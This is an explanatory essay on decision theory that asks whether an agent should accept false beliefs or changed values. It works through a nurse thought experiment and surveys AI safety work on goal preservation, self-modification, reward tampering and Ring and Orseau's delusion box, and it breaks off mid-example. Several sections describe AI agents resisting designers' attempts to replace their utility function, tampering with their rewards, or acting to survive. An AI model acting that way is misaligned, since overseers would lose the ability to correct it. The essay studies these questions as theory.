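# False beliefs or changed values: which should a rational agent accept when it cannot keep both intact?

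## What the choice is, and the terms it needs

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Its choices depend on its beliefs about the world and on its values, meaning what it wants. The question here is whether a rational agent should keep its beliefs accurate or its values unchanged when it cannot do both.

Suppose a nurse who runs a small clinic must take one of two drugs. The first will make her believe that the worse of two medicines for a common infection is the better one, though she will still want her patients to recover. The second will leave her knowledge of medicines intact, but she will stop caring whether patients recover and care instead about the commission a supplier pays her on the worse medicine. On the first day, she will write the same prescriptions whichever drug she took. She knows all this before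 she chooses. Which drug should she take?

The records are no help because an action results from a belief and a want together, and different pairs can produce the same action. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, finds this pattern in Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and walks away. In one version, the fox has lost his taste for grapes. In another, he has come to believe that these grapes are sour. In a third, he has decided that grapes are food for low-lives, which Bovens counts as a change of frame, meaning that the fox now sees the same grapes in a less flattering light. Bovens adds that real cases usually mix the three, so the case of the nurse's two drugs is neater than most real ones.

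### Map, credence and utility

An agent's map is an informal term for everything it believes about the world, including how confident it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, uses the image in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, where a false belief is a map that does not correspond to the territory. The formal counterpart is a credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

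An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake. Decision theorists represent them with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who has a credence of 0.6 in rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with her hands free has 10.

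Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

She should take the umbrella. If her credences stay the same but her utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so she should leave it. She should also leave it if she keeps her first utilities but her credence in rain falls to 0.4, because taking it is still worth 5 and leaving it is worth 6. As on the nurse's first day, someone who saw her set out without an umbrella could not tell whether her forecast or her tastes had changed.

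The example also shows how small a change of values can be and still matter. Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, and only the distances between them differ. A drug could alter what the nurse does without reversing a single one of her preferences between outcomes, simply by making her mind a bad outcome a little less. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision at all, so decision theorists do not count that as a change of values.)

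### Direction of fit

Even if beliefs and desires can stand in for each other in explaining an act, they are usually treated as different kinds of thing because they have opposite directions of fit. Beliefs should match the world, while desires aim to make the world match them. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example of a man who shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list and the purchases disagree, the shopper has made the mistake, but if the detective's record and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the record. The list works like a desire and the record like a belief, although both may contain exactly the same words.

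*Direction of fit*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference between desires and beliefs with a robot that shakes hands by following a prior model of the handshake. One parameter sets how far the robot revises that model when it meets a real hand. When the parameter is low, the robot forces the other person's hand into the expected motion, so the model behaves like a desire. When it is high, the robot goes limp and follows the other person's hand, so the model behaves like a belief.

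After a month or so in the clinic, if both nurses see a file showing that patients on their favoured medicine recover more slowly, the nurse who took the first drug has a reason to change what she prescribes. The file gives the nurse who took the second drug no such reason, because she already knew what it shows.

Michael Smith, a philosopher of action, tried in 1994 to turn this contrast into a definition. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire for it tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring it about. Sobel and Copp find exceptions to both parts of the definition. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants her team to win, but stops wanting it once the team starts losing. Adding that the person must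 take the perception to be accurate would make the definition of belief circular, because taking a perception to be accurate is itself a belief. This is a good objection to using direction of fit to say what beliefs and desires are. It matters much less here, since Sobel and Copp accept that different norms apply to the two, and the nurse's problem depends only on that difference.

### Corruption and legitimate change

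There is usually nothing wrong with a change in beliefs or values. A nurse who reads a sound trial and stops trusting a medicine has changed her beliefs as she should. If years with dying patients and much thought lead her to care more about their comfort and less about adding weeks to their lives, her values have changed, but few people would call her damaged. Both of the nurse's drugs cause corruption, which here means a change in beliefs that the evidence does not warrant or a change in values that the agent would reject beforehand.

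The definition awkwardly uses a different test for each half. Beliefs have a fairly exact standard. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* lists conditionalization among the norms that philosophers typically apply to credences. Under this norm, an agent that learns some evidence should move its credence in each claim to the credence it previously had in that claim on the supposition of that evidence. Values have no comparable rule. In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that we test beliefs for truth, but can criticise a value only by holding some other value fixed, or else outgrow it by coming to value more fully something we already care about. The economist Robin Hanson replies that beliefs are not so different, since nobody can question one belief without relying on others. He has a point, but evidence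 can still surprise a believer from outside, and this has no obvious parallel for values.

So the test for values depends on what the agent would have said beforehand, which favours the earlier self. Under this test, a cruel man who would have fought any attempt to make him kind counts as corrupted once he is kind. Some writers want a standard based on how the change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. The two approaches agree about the nurse, because she would reject the second drug's effect and it would happen without any reflection on her part.

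### What exactly has gone wrong

"A false belief" covers several kinds of damage. The first drug plants one. A different drug might erase what the nurse knew about the two medicines, leaving her with a credence of 0.5 that either is better. She would then be missing a belief, but she could notice the gap and look up the answer. Bovens similarly distinguishes between deleting, editing and overwriting painful beliefs as ways of coping with them. The distinction also matters in medical ethics. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* sets out the common argument that a patient who acts on a relevant false belief is less than fully autonomous. Some add that a patient who chooses to stay ignorant leaves the matter to chance.

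Damage to the way an agent reads evidence is worse than either a false belief or a changed value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Allison, who believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties although most of the evidence available to her suggests otherwise. On the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, this is self-deception because Allison's wishes bias how she treats the evidence. If someone corrects her on one point, the same bias will still affect how she treats the next. The article also describes an official who destroys the records of her own wrongdoing, plants false diary entries, and a year later has forgotten doing so. She reads the diary, reasons sensibly from it, and wrongly concludes that she is innocent, because she corrupted the evidence rather than her way of reasoning about it. An argument for accepting a false belief like the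 official's may not apply to a mind like Allison's.

Changes of value need similar care, because most of what people call a change in what they want is a change of means. *Which values are stable under ontology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a boy who hurries home for the cake his mother promised, only to learn that she had no time to bake it. His plans for the evening and his beliefs change, but he values cake as much as before. Similarly, when a nurse switches medicines after reading a trial, her final goal is still recovery, and the medicine was a means to it. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), call a change fundamental when it does not come from learning more about something the person already wanted. They argue that such changes happen, but allow that a sceptic might hold that, despite appearances, only our information ever changes, in which case nothing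 could do what the second drug does.

People can also be wrong about their own values. *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov and Zack_M_Davis, holds that rationality cannot constrain what you want, except where what you thought you wanted was inconsistent or differed from what you actually wanted. Discovering such a mistake corrects your beliefs about your values rather than changing the values themselves, though the two can look the same to an observer.

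### Three readings of "should"

Which drug should the nurse take? The question has at least three meanings, and they need not have the same answer.

The question of which drug the nurse should take may be one of instrumental rationality, meaning what best serves her present values, given her present beliefs. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "should" in this sense and treats it as a separate question whether the agent's beliefs and goals are themselves reasonable. Tonight the nurse cares about her patients, so on this reading she should compare how they would fare after each drug. The answer depends on when one asks. Once she has taken the second drug, prescribing the worse medicine is instrumentally rational because it serves her new values. Once she has taken the first, she resembles a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*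 (2013) who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that, unknown to her, holds petrol. She should pour it given what she believes, but not given the facts.

Or "should" may refer to the standards of good belief. Epistemic rationality is believing what the evidence supports, which is not quite the same as believing what is true, since good evidence sometimes misleads. By these standards, only the first drug harms the nurse. Evidentialists say that only evidence can be a reason to believe something, while pragmatists say that usefulness sometimes can be one too.

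Finally, someone other than the agent may be asking the question. The nurse's patients want the right medicine, whether or not her choice honours the values she holds tonight. The same encyclopedia article describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button would do it. By his own values he should keep both his true beliefs and his aims, but any bystander would be glad to see him lose either. A designer of artificial agents is also a bystander, but one who can decide what the agent will be like. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that pursues one utility function up to a certain point and another afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. A designer who expects to correct mistakes has reason to want that indifference, whatever would be best by the agent's first utility function.

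Much disagreement about the choice comes from mixing these readings of "rational". One person says that no rational agent should accept a false belief, meaning that doing so breaks the rules of good belief. Another says that a rational agent should accept one if it protects what the agent cares about, meaning that doing so serves the agent's values. These two claims don't contradict each other. Yudkowsky advises dropping the word "rational" in such cases and stating the more specific claim.

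Even people who agree on what the question means can take four positions. Those who would protect the values argue that an agent judges every option, including whether to become a different agent, by what it wants now, and so has reason to accept a false belief rather than a changed goal. Those who would protect the beliefs answer that an agent with false beliefs cannot reliably serve any values. They can cite Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which concluded that a device for falsifying an agent's own observations defeats the purposes of three kinds of artificial agent but not of one that seeks knowledge. Others refuse to rank the two in general and would have the agent work out in each case which loss would be worse for it. The remaining group rejects the division itself. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raises their doubt about why preferences should be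 split into beliefs and values at all.

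## The case for keeping the values and accepting false beliefs

An agent choosing between a false belief and a changed value has to judge both options by its current values, because it has no others. For the nurse, the argument then goes as follows.

1. Tonight she wants her patients to recover, so she compares the drugs by how many patients would recover after each.
2. That depends on what she will do in the clinic afterwards, so she must predict how her later self will choose.
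3. After the second drug, her later self will choose whatever earns the most commission, and patients will recover only where their recovery happens to pay.
4. After the first drug, her later self will still choose whatever she thinks will help patients recover. She will be wrong about one infection and right about most other things.
5. She should therefore expect more recoveries after the first drug, and take it.

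This is an argument about instrumental rationality. She has reason to keep her values because her patients will do worse if she does not, which is the same kind of reason she has to keep the vaccine fridge running. The argument does not imply that the false belief is a good belief or that her values have special worth.

The conclusion usually holds, but the third and fourth steps depend on the details. A drug that made her care slightly more about children than about adults would change few of her prescriptions, while one that convinced her that every medicine is poison would change all of them. If those were her options, she should take the drug that changes her values.

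### Omohundro and Bostrom on goal preservation

Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present values from change. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI system able to rewrite itself would have this tendency. If such a system garbled the internal description of its goals, it might act in ways that failed to achieve its present goals. That would be a catastrophe by the standard of those goals, as a breakdown would be, so the system has reason to study any change carefully before making it.

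In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains that a faster algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, and that a slight change of goal can do harm for just as long, judged by its present goals. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He also expects such systems to spell out goals that their programmers left implicit in a complicated algorithm, because later versions will modify themselves too and can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

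The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling one.

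Both writers also list cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let others see this to deter them from harming it. It might come to value keeping its promises for their own sake, so that others will trade with it. It might delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and covers situations that will almost never arise. An agent may also have goals about its own goals, as when someone wants to become motivated by compassion. In all these cases the change serves the agent's present values, so they are exceptions to goal preservation but not to the reasoning behind it. Bostrom thinks the same may be true of people who decide to have a child. They may not particularly like children yet, but they expect to value this one for its own sake, and they may already want to become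 people who do.

These arguments do not show that an agent should put its values before its beliefs. Omohundro expects the same systems to protect whatever they use to measure their success. A chess robot that wants to win games has reason to keep its count of wins accurate, although one that wants the count itself to be as high as possible may simply raise it. Bostrom likewise argues that better reasoning and more information help an agent achieve most goals.

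The nurse's argument depends on the claim that losing a value is usually worse than losing a true belief. Bostrom does not make that claim, though he does explain why some false beliefs do little harm. Information that will never affect a decision is useless to an agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake, and incoherent credences do little harm to someone who never meets a bookmaker able to exploit them. But under his storage exception, an agent also loses little by giving up a goal that never affects its decisions. A better reason to accept the claim is that final goals tend to affect more decisions than beliefs do. The nurse's concern for recovery guides nearly everything she does at work, whereas her opinion of the two medicines matters for only one infection.

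### The Gandhi pill

Writers on AI often illustrate goal preservation with a story about Gandhi. In the version told by Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, and he regards those deaths as bad. The entry applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so by default the system will not make the change.

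Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from being able to keep them. An agent will want them if it chooses by consequences and understands how its own code affects the world. To keep them, it must also be skilled enough at rewriting itself to know which changes would leave its goals intact, or cautious enough to avoid modifying itself until it is.

Gandhi might have a reason to accept the pill in unusual circumstances. The LessWrong user erratio describes a pill that makes murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leaves his other values alone, and supposes that only Gandhi can kill a researcher who is about to complete a dangerous AI. Judged by his present values, Gandhi may have reason to take the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die, but he should refuse it if he cares about never killing anyone himself.

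His values can also change gradually. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay on the same forum, someone offers Gandhi $1 million for every pill he takes that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. He accepts the first pill because he could give the money to charity and, with 99% of his reluctance, would behave almost exactly as before. Suppose he is willing to go down to 95%. After five pills he cares less about pacifism, and 90% now seems acceptable. At 90% he is content with 85%, and so on until he is a murderer. The essay suggests that he commit to a limit at the start, for instance by giving his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more than five pills.

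At every stage this Gandhi judges by his current values, as the argument recommends. But he mispredicts the first pill's effect, because he counts only the 1% loss of pacifism and overlooks that the pill also makes him more likely to take the later ones.

Gandhi can refuse the murder pill, but the nurse cannot refuse both drugs. To make the cases more alike, suppose Gandhi must take either the murder pill or a pill that will make him believe a clean village well is poisoned. After the second pill, he would warn people away from the well and perhaps help them dig another. By his present values, some wasted digging is far better than a series of murders.

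### What Everitt and colleagues proved

The story assumes that Gandhi foresees what he would do after taking the pill and judges it by his present values. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They showed that it holds for agents that do both but fails for two other kinds of agent.

In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, the agent acts at each time step and the environment returns a percept, such as the state of a chess game and a reward. The agent's belief, ρ, gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts. Its policy, π, determines the next action. Its utility function, u, gives each history a score from 0 to 1, and each further step into the future multiplies the score by γ, a discount factor below 1. To allow for self-modification, every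 action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy instead. In both versions, the agent can choose to keep its current utility function or policy.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its original utility function, u₁, is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its last move was legal and on whether it or its opponent has just won. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command that replaces u₁ with u′, which gives every history the top score of 1.

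An example with invented numbers shows how the three kinds of agent differ. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.8 per step. After the switch, all moves would be equally good under u′, so it would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step. Suppose also that it can add the command to an ordinary move. A constant score of s per step has a total value of s / (1 − γ), so playing on as before is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.

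| Agent | Scores the future by | Assumes its later moves will come from | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of switching to u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have at each step | its present policy or its future one (the result is the same) | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will really have | 8 | 1.7 |

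The hedonistic agent types the command. Theorem 14 proves that, by the hedonistic way of reckoning, no other policy can do better. If π′ is the policy that always selects u′, then for every policy π and every history h,

V_he(π, h) ≤ V_he(π′, h) = 1 / (1 − γ)

where V_he(π, h) is the value of following π after h. With γ at 0.9, that maximum is 10. In the worst case, Everitt and colleagues warn, such an agent would afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people could find it hard to stop.

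The ignorant agent expects to go on playing good chess whatever it types. Theorem 15 makes the point general. Let π and π̃ be policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at one step. Then

V_ig(π̃, h) = V_ig(π, h)

provided that past modifications do not themselves affect the agent's utilities, beliefs or later choices. An agent of this kind has no reason to change itself and no reason to avoid doing so, which means that it may damage itself by accident. The paper's notion of self-modification is broad enough to include a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

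The realistic agent predicts how it would actually play after the switch. It expects 0.8 from its present move and 0.1 from each later one, and it scores both by u₁:

0.8 + 0.9 × (0.1 / 0.1) = 1.7

So it keeps u₁. In Theorem 16, π₁ is an initial policy that is optimal by the realistic reckoning, and πₜ is whatever policy the agent has by step t, after any changes it has chosen to make. For every history h that the agent actually reaches,

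Q_re(h, πₜ(h)) = Q_re(h, π₁(h))

where Q_re(h, a) is the expected value, judged by u₁, of taking action a after h. In words, the agent may have rewritten itself many times, but the action it now chooses is as good by its original utility function as the one its original policy would have chosen.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would make a worse move after some percept. Its beliefs give every percept a probability above zero, so even one worse move makes the new policy worth less than π₁. The agent will therefore not pick it, so its next policy is optimal too, and the same reasoning covers the step after that. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies the agent, which is true of ignorant agents as well.

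These results correct Omohundro's argument by showing that intelligence alone does not make an agent preserve its goals. The agent must also foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present utility function. An agent that instead judges each future step by the utility function it will have then has a reason to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues associate this design with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

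Theorem 16 also relies on strong assumptions. The agent starts with an optimal policy, which no real agent could work out in a complicated world. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly which of its actions would modify it and how, and that nobody else can change its utility function. It does not guarantee that u₁ was a good utility function, and if the designers got it wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to replace it. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to get high rewards for lost games, which resembles the falsified observations that Ring and Orseau studied.

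The crucial assumption for the nurse's choice is that self-modification leaves beliefs unchanged. The same ρ predicts the agent's percepts however the agent modifies itself, so no action in the model lets it keep its utility function by accepting a false belief. The theorem therefore supports preserving goals, but it does not show that values should take priority over beliefs.

The version in which the agent picks its next policy comes closer to ranking false beliefs against changed values. A player with false beliefs about chess follows some policy, and a realistic agent could consider adopting it. The agent would refuse if that policy led to worse moves, just as it refuses u′. But it can refuse both only because it is free to stay as it is. If it had to accept one, it would have to work out which successor would earn more reward by u₁, and that could be either.

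### A captive who deceives himself

In an example from shard theory, an account of how reward shapes what people and AI systems want, a man adopts a false belief to keep his values. A kidnapper ties him to a chair and prepares to stimulate the reward circuits of his brain, hoping to turn him into an addict who wants only more stimulation. According to the theory, the man, who knows what is coming, can in principle keep his values intact. To do so, he must have convinced himself by the time the current comes on that he is doing something he already values, such as saving a puppy's life.

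This answer assumes that a person's values are learned influences on his decisions ("shards"), each active in certain situations. It also assumes that reward strengthens whichever thoughts and actions the brain identifies as having led to it, and that the brain can identify these only from its own contents. Suppose kidnappers blindfolded someone and stimulated his tongue to imitate a lollipop perfectly. He would not come to value the stimulation, because as far as his brain could tell he was eating a lollipop. Similarly, if the captive is absorbed in thinking about the puppy when the reward arrives, the reward strengthens his altruism.

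The self-deception has to be thorough, because if the captive pictures the puppy while still thinking about the electrode, the reward may strengthen his interest in the electrode. People probably cannot deceive themselves this thoroughly, although an AI system might be able to build an exception into its own learning process. Even then, the trick would work only against rare and predictable attacks, because an agent that keeps detaching its thoughts from its surroundings cannot do much else. It also offers no protection against value changes that do not come through reward.

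The captive's case gives the nurse limited support, because his false belief need last only as long as the stimulation, and he needs an accurate belief about the kidnapper's plans to prepare the false one. Shard theory also gives an example of someone who loses her values through self-deception. An atheist who is dating a religious man tells herself that going to church with him is respectful and interesting, and that she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. Going makes him happy, which she finds rewarding, and eventually she converts. If she had admitted that the plan would lead to her conversion, her other values would have weighed against it.

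### The asymmetry argument

The nurse's false belief, unlike the captive's pretence, would last until something corrected it. According to the asymmetry argument, something probably would, because an agent with sound values wants to correct its errors. If its values had changed, it would want to keep the new ones.

After the first drug, the nurse still cares about her patients' recovery, and her mistake gets in the way of it. She therefore has reason to read new trials, count recoveries and listen to a colleague who disagrees with her. After the second drug, she has no reason to do any of this for her patients' sake. If someone offered her an antidote, she would refuse it by the same reasoning Gandhi uses to refuse the murder pill, which would earlier have protected her old values. The antidote would make her care about recovery again, so she would earn less commission, which is bad by her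 new values.

More knowledge would not bring her old values back either, if Bostrom is right that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Nor would her new values make her irrational under decision theory, which, as Vladimir_Nesov and Zack_M_Davis point out, does not specify what an agent should want. Her accurate beliefs could even make things worse for her patients, because she would know which of them were least likely to notice a poor treatment.

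Suppose, as a rough illustration, that either drug would lead to ten fewer recoveries a month and that the nurse will stay at the clinic for ten years. After the first drug, she has a one in five chance each month of discovering her mistake, so the false belief lasts five months on average and prevents 50 recoveries. After the second drug, she never wants to change back, so 1,200 recoveries are prevented. The false belief would be the worse choice only if it did more than 24 times as much harm each month as the changed values.

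Someone could reject the argument by claiming that knowledge can change final goals. Suppose that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. A nurse who took the second drug and kept her true beliefs might then reason her way back to caring about her patients. Bostrom does not rule out such facts, but he argues that an agent could be extremely good at prediction and planning and still lack what it needs to understand them.

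Real people's values may also change less completely than they do under the second drug. Bostrom notes that human goals can be inconsistent and that people may want to change some of them to reduce the conflict. A nurse who had come to love commission but still cared somewhat about her patients might want the antidote. The asymmetry is therefore strongest when none of the old values remain, and how far it holds for real people is an empirical question.

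### When good values do terrible things

The most obvious objection is that a false belief can lead an agent with good values to do terrible harm. Suppose Gandhi's second pill would make him believe a poisoned well is clean. He would lead thirsty villagers to it, and the more he cared about them, the more of them he would bring. A Gandhi who wanted to kill, but had to do it one victim at a time and avoid arrest, might cause fewer deaths.

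Defenders of keeping the values can reply that the two Gandhis would respond differently to the first death. The one with the false belief would be horrified and try to find out what had happened, and he would close the well if he traced the death to the water, whereas the one who wanted to kill would count the death as a success. The defenders can also reply that they claimed only that accepting the false belief is usually better. A Gandhi who knows what each pill does can work out that this belief is too dangerous to accept.

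The reply is convincing when the harm appears early, can be undone and makes the mistake clear. It is much weaker if the well kills a hundred people in an afternoon, or if the poison takes years to act. It also fails if the pill makes Gandhi believe that something else, such as a fever in the village, is causing the deaths, because he would then treat each new death as further evidence of fever.

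Caring about results also doesn't guarantee that an agent will check its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues note that agents need to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse to test whether their picture of the world is right. Exploring typically lowers expected utility by the agent's own calculation, so a realistic agent may change itself into one that never explores. It would keep its utility function but could be stuck with a false picture of the world for good. The nurse could get stuck in the same way without changing herself. If the first drug made her so sure of the worse medicine that trying the other seemed a needless risk to her patients, she might never discover her mistake. Over ten years, that would mean 1,200 fewer recoveries, the same loss as with the second drug.

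## The case for keeping the beliefs accurate and accepting changed values

A nurse who is so sure of the worse of two medicines that she never tries the other can harm her patients as much as a nurse who has stopped caring about them. Those who would protect an agent's beliefs think that false beliefs often do this kind of harm, because values affect the world only through beliefs. A nurse's concern for her patients helps them only if she acts on it, and how she acts depends on what she believes about medicines, doses and symptoms. If some of those beliefs are false, caring more will only make her act on the mistake more diligently. To judge how much harm a false belief would do, she has to estimate how many of her later decisions will rest on it, and there are reasons to think that she will guess too low.

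### How one false belief leads to others

Yudkowsky argues in *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) that anyone who protects one falsehood soon has to defend others. He imagines someone who believes there is a dragon in his garage. Asked for evidence, the believer answers that beliefs about dragons don't need any. His questioner explains that they do, because a map drawn by someone who never looked at the streets will almost certainly be wrong. The believer replies that "almost certainly" still leaves a chance. To protect one mistake about a garage, the believer has adopted a bad rule for forming beliefs, which he can apply to anything. Yudkowsky sees the same progression in creationists, who misstate particular facts about living things, then the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by a theory.

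A false belief can also spread when the person reasons perfectly well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first drug leaves the nurse completely certain that the worse medicine is the better one. A medical journal then publishes a trial that found the opposite. Before reading it, she had a credence of 0.9 that the journal was reliable. She thinks that a reliable journal reports the right result 95% of the time and that an unreliable one is as likely to report either result. Since she cannot doubt the medicine, she has to doubt the journal, and her credence that it is reliable falls to

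0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If the drug leaves her certain that the worse medicine is better, she will eventually also ignore what the journal reports about other medicines, including some she was right about before. If it leaves her confident but not certain, with a credence of 0.9 in the worse medicine, a second trial with the same result lowers that credence to 0.08.

| | Before | After one trial | After two trials |
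|---|---|---|---|
| Certain nurse: trust in the journal | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Confident nurse: trust in the journal | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Confident nurse: belief in the worse medicine | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The confident nurse doubts the journal a little at first, but the second trial restores some of her trust in it, and she is well on the way to changing her prescriptions. Both nurses follow conditionalization, but the other nurse cannot revise her false belief, so she has to revise everything connected to it instead, which spreads the error.

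This fits a limit that Yudkowsky puts on his own argument. He allows that a false belief need not do lasting harm if the person drops it when she discovers the mistake. The dangerous false beliefs are those she thinks she ought to protect. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* he also grants that not every lie gets out of control, though people often fail to imagine all the facts they would have to distort. He accidentally illustrated this when he suggested that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, and a geologist wrote in to explain that most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

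*The Truth and Instrumental Rationality*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, includes a story about a guide who adopts a false belief for a single decision. He is leading five frightened people away from a deadly threat, and they will cross a river only if he crosses first and looks calm. One of the stepping stones turns out to be the head of a person struggling to stay above water. The guide decides that one death is better than five, so he stares at the head for an hour until he believes it is a stone. The other stepping stones are heads too, but when they splutter and shift under his feet, he now thinks that this is what stones do, and twenty people drown.

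Readers discussing the post gave two reasons to expect such surprises. Someone who adopts a false belief cannot reliably predict which later decisions will use it as a premise. And when one of those decisions goes wrong, the same belief may hide the harm from her, so she learns nothing from it. Other readers objected that the harm from a false belief is finite and sometimes outweighed by the benefits, that one strange story cannot prove a general rule, and that many people keep certain beliefs apart from the rest of their thinking, as some liberal religious believers do. These are fair objections to a ban on false beliefs, and in some decision problems an agent can even work out in advance the most it could lose from a given error. But the guide's own estimate of the harm was one death, which is still a reason for caution.

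Changed values also affect later decisions, usually more of them than a false belief does, but the nurse may find their effects easier to foresee. She knows that after the second drug she will prescribe whatever earns the most commission and will be good at working out what that is. So tonight she could persuade the supplier to pay her for each patient who recovers, and her later self would then treat patients well for the money. A false belief is harder to plan around if she doesn't know which decisions it will affect. Changed values have this advantage only if her new goal is simple and she knows in advance what it will be, and many changes of value meet neither condition.

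### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau examined whether an agent would ever distort its own view of the world if nobody forced it to. They used an imaginary device called a delusion box. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program. The world returns an observation, the program alters it in whatever way the agent chose, and the agent receives the altered version. They considered four utility functions, and whether an agent uses the box depends on which one it has.

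A reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its credence that its world contains such a box, and r̄ the average reward that it expects without using one. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world with no box would pay the full reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

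P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83. The agent will eventually pass it by exploring, because the box is really there.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. If three faked observations would be enough and the real work would take ten steps, the agent will use the box whenever its credence that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128 (less than 1%). The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes errors because the world is complicated, so it programs the box to show something simple.

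Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that will not consistently use the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible, and a box that shows it what it has chosen to see gives it no information about the world behind the box. They present all of this as argument rather than full proof, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of its environment. They expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn about its environment.

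Despite the box's name, none of these agents has to believe anything false. The reinforcement-learning agent can know that it set the reward itself, and it can leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them, but a person who puts on a blindfold isn't deceived about the room. The box is therefore better evidence about badly chosen utility functions than about agents that hold false beliefs.

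Ring and Orseau's next step offers more support for keeping beliefs accurate. They let the world rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. The reinforcement-learning agent now behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because only a change to its code could end its supply of perfect rewards. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma because it must look at the real world to see threats coming, but looking leads it to make prediction errors. Even an agent whose utility function gives no weight to truth therefore needs some accurate beliefs to survive.

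### Values that are about the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the problem to what the utility function scores. Ring and Orseau's agents score their histories of observations. Hibbard's agent first uses its observations and actions to infer a model of the world, and then scores the state of the world according to that model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not his opinion of how the dogs are doing.

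One of his two examples has a variable that is either true or false and that the agent can observe directly. It keeps its value for four steps and is then equally likely to take either value. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it gets three guesses in every four right, and the fourth right half the time:

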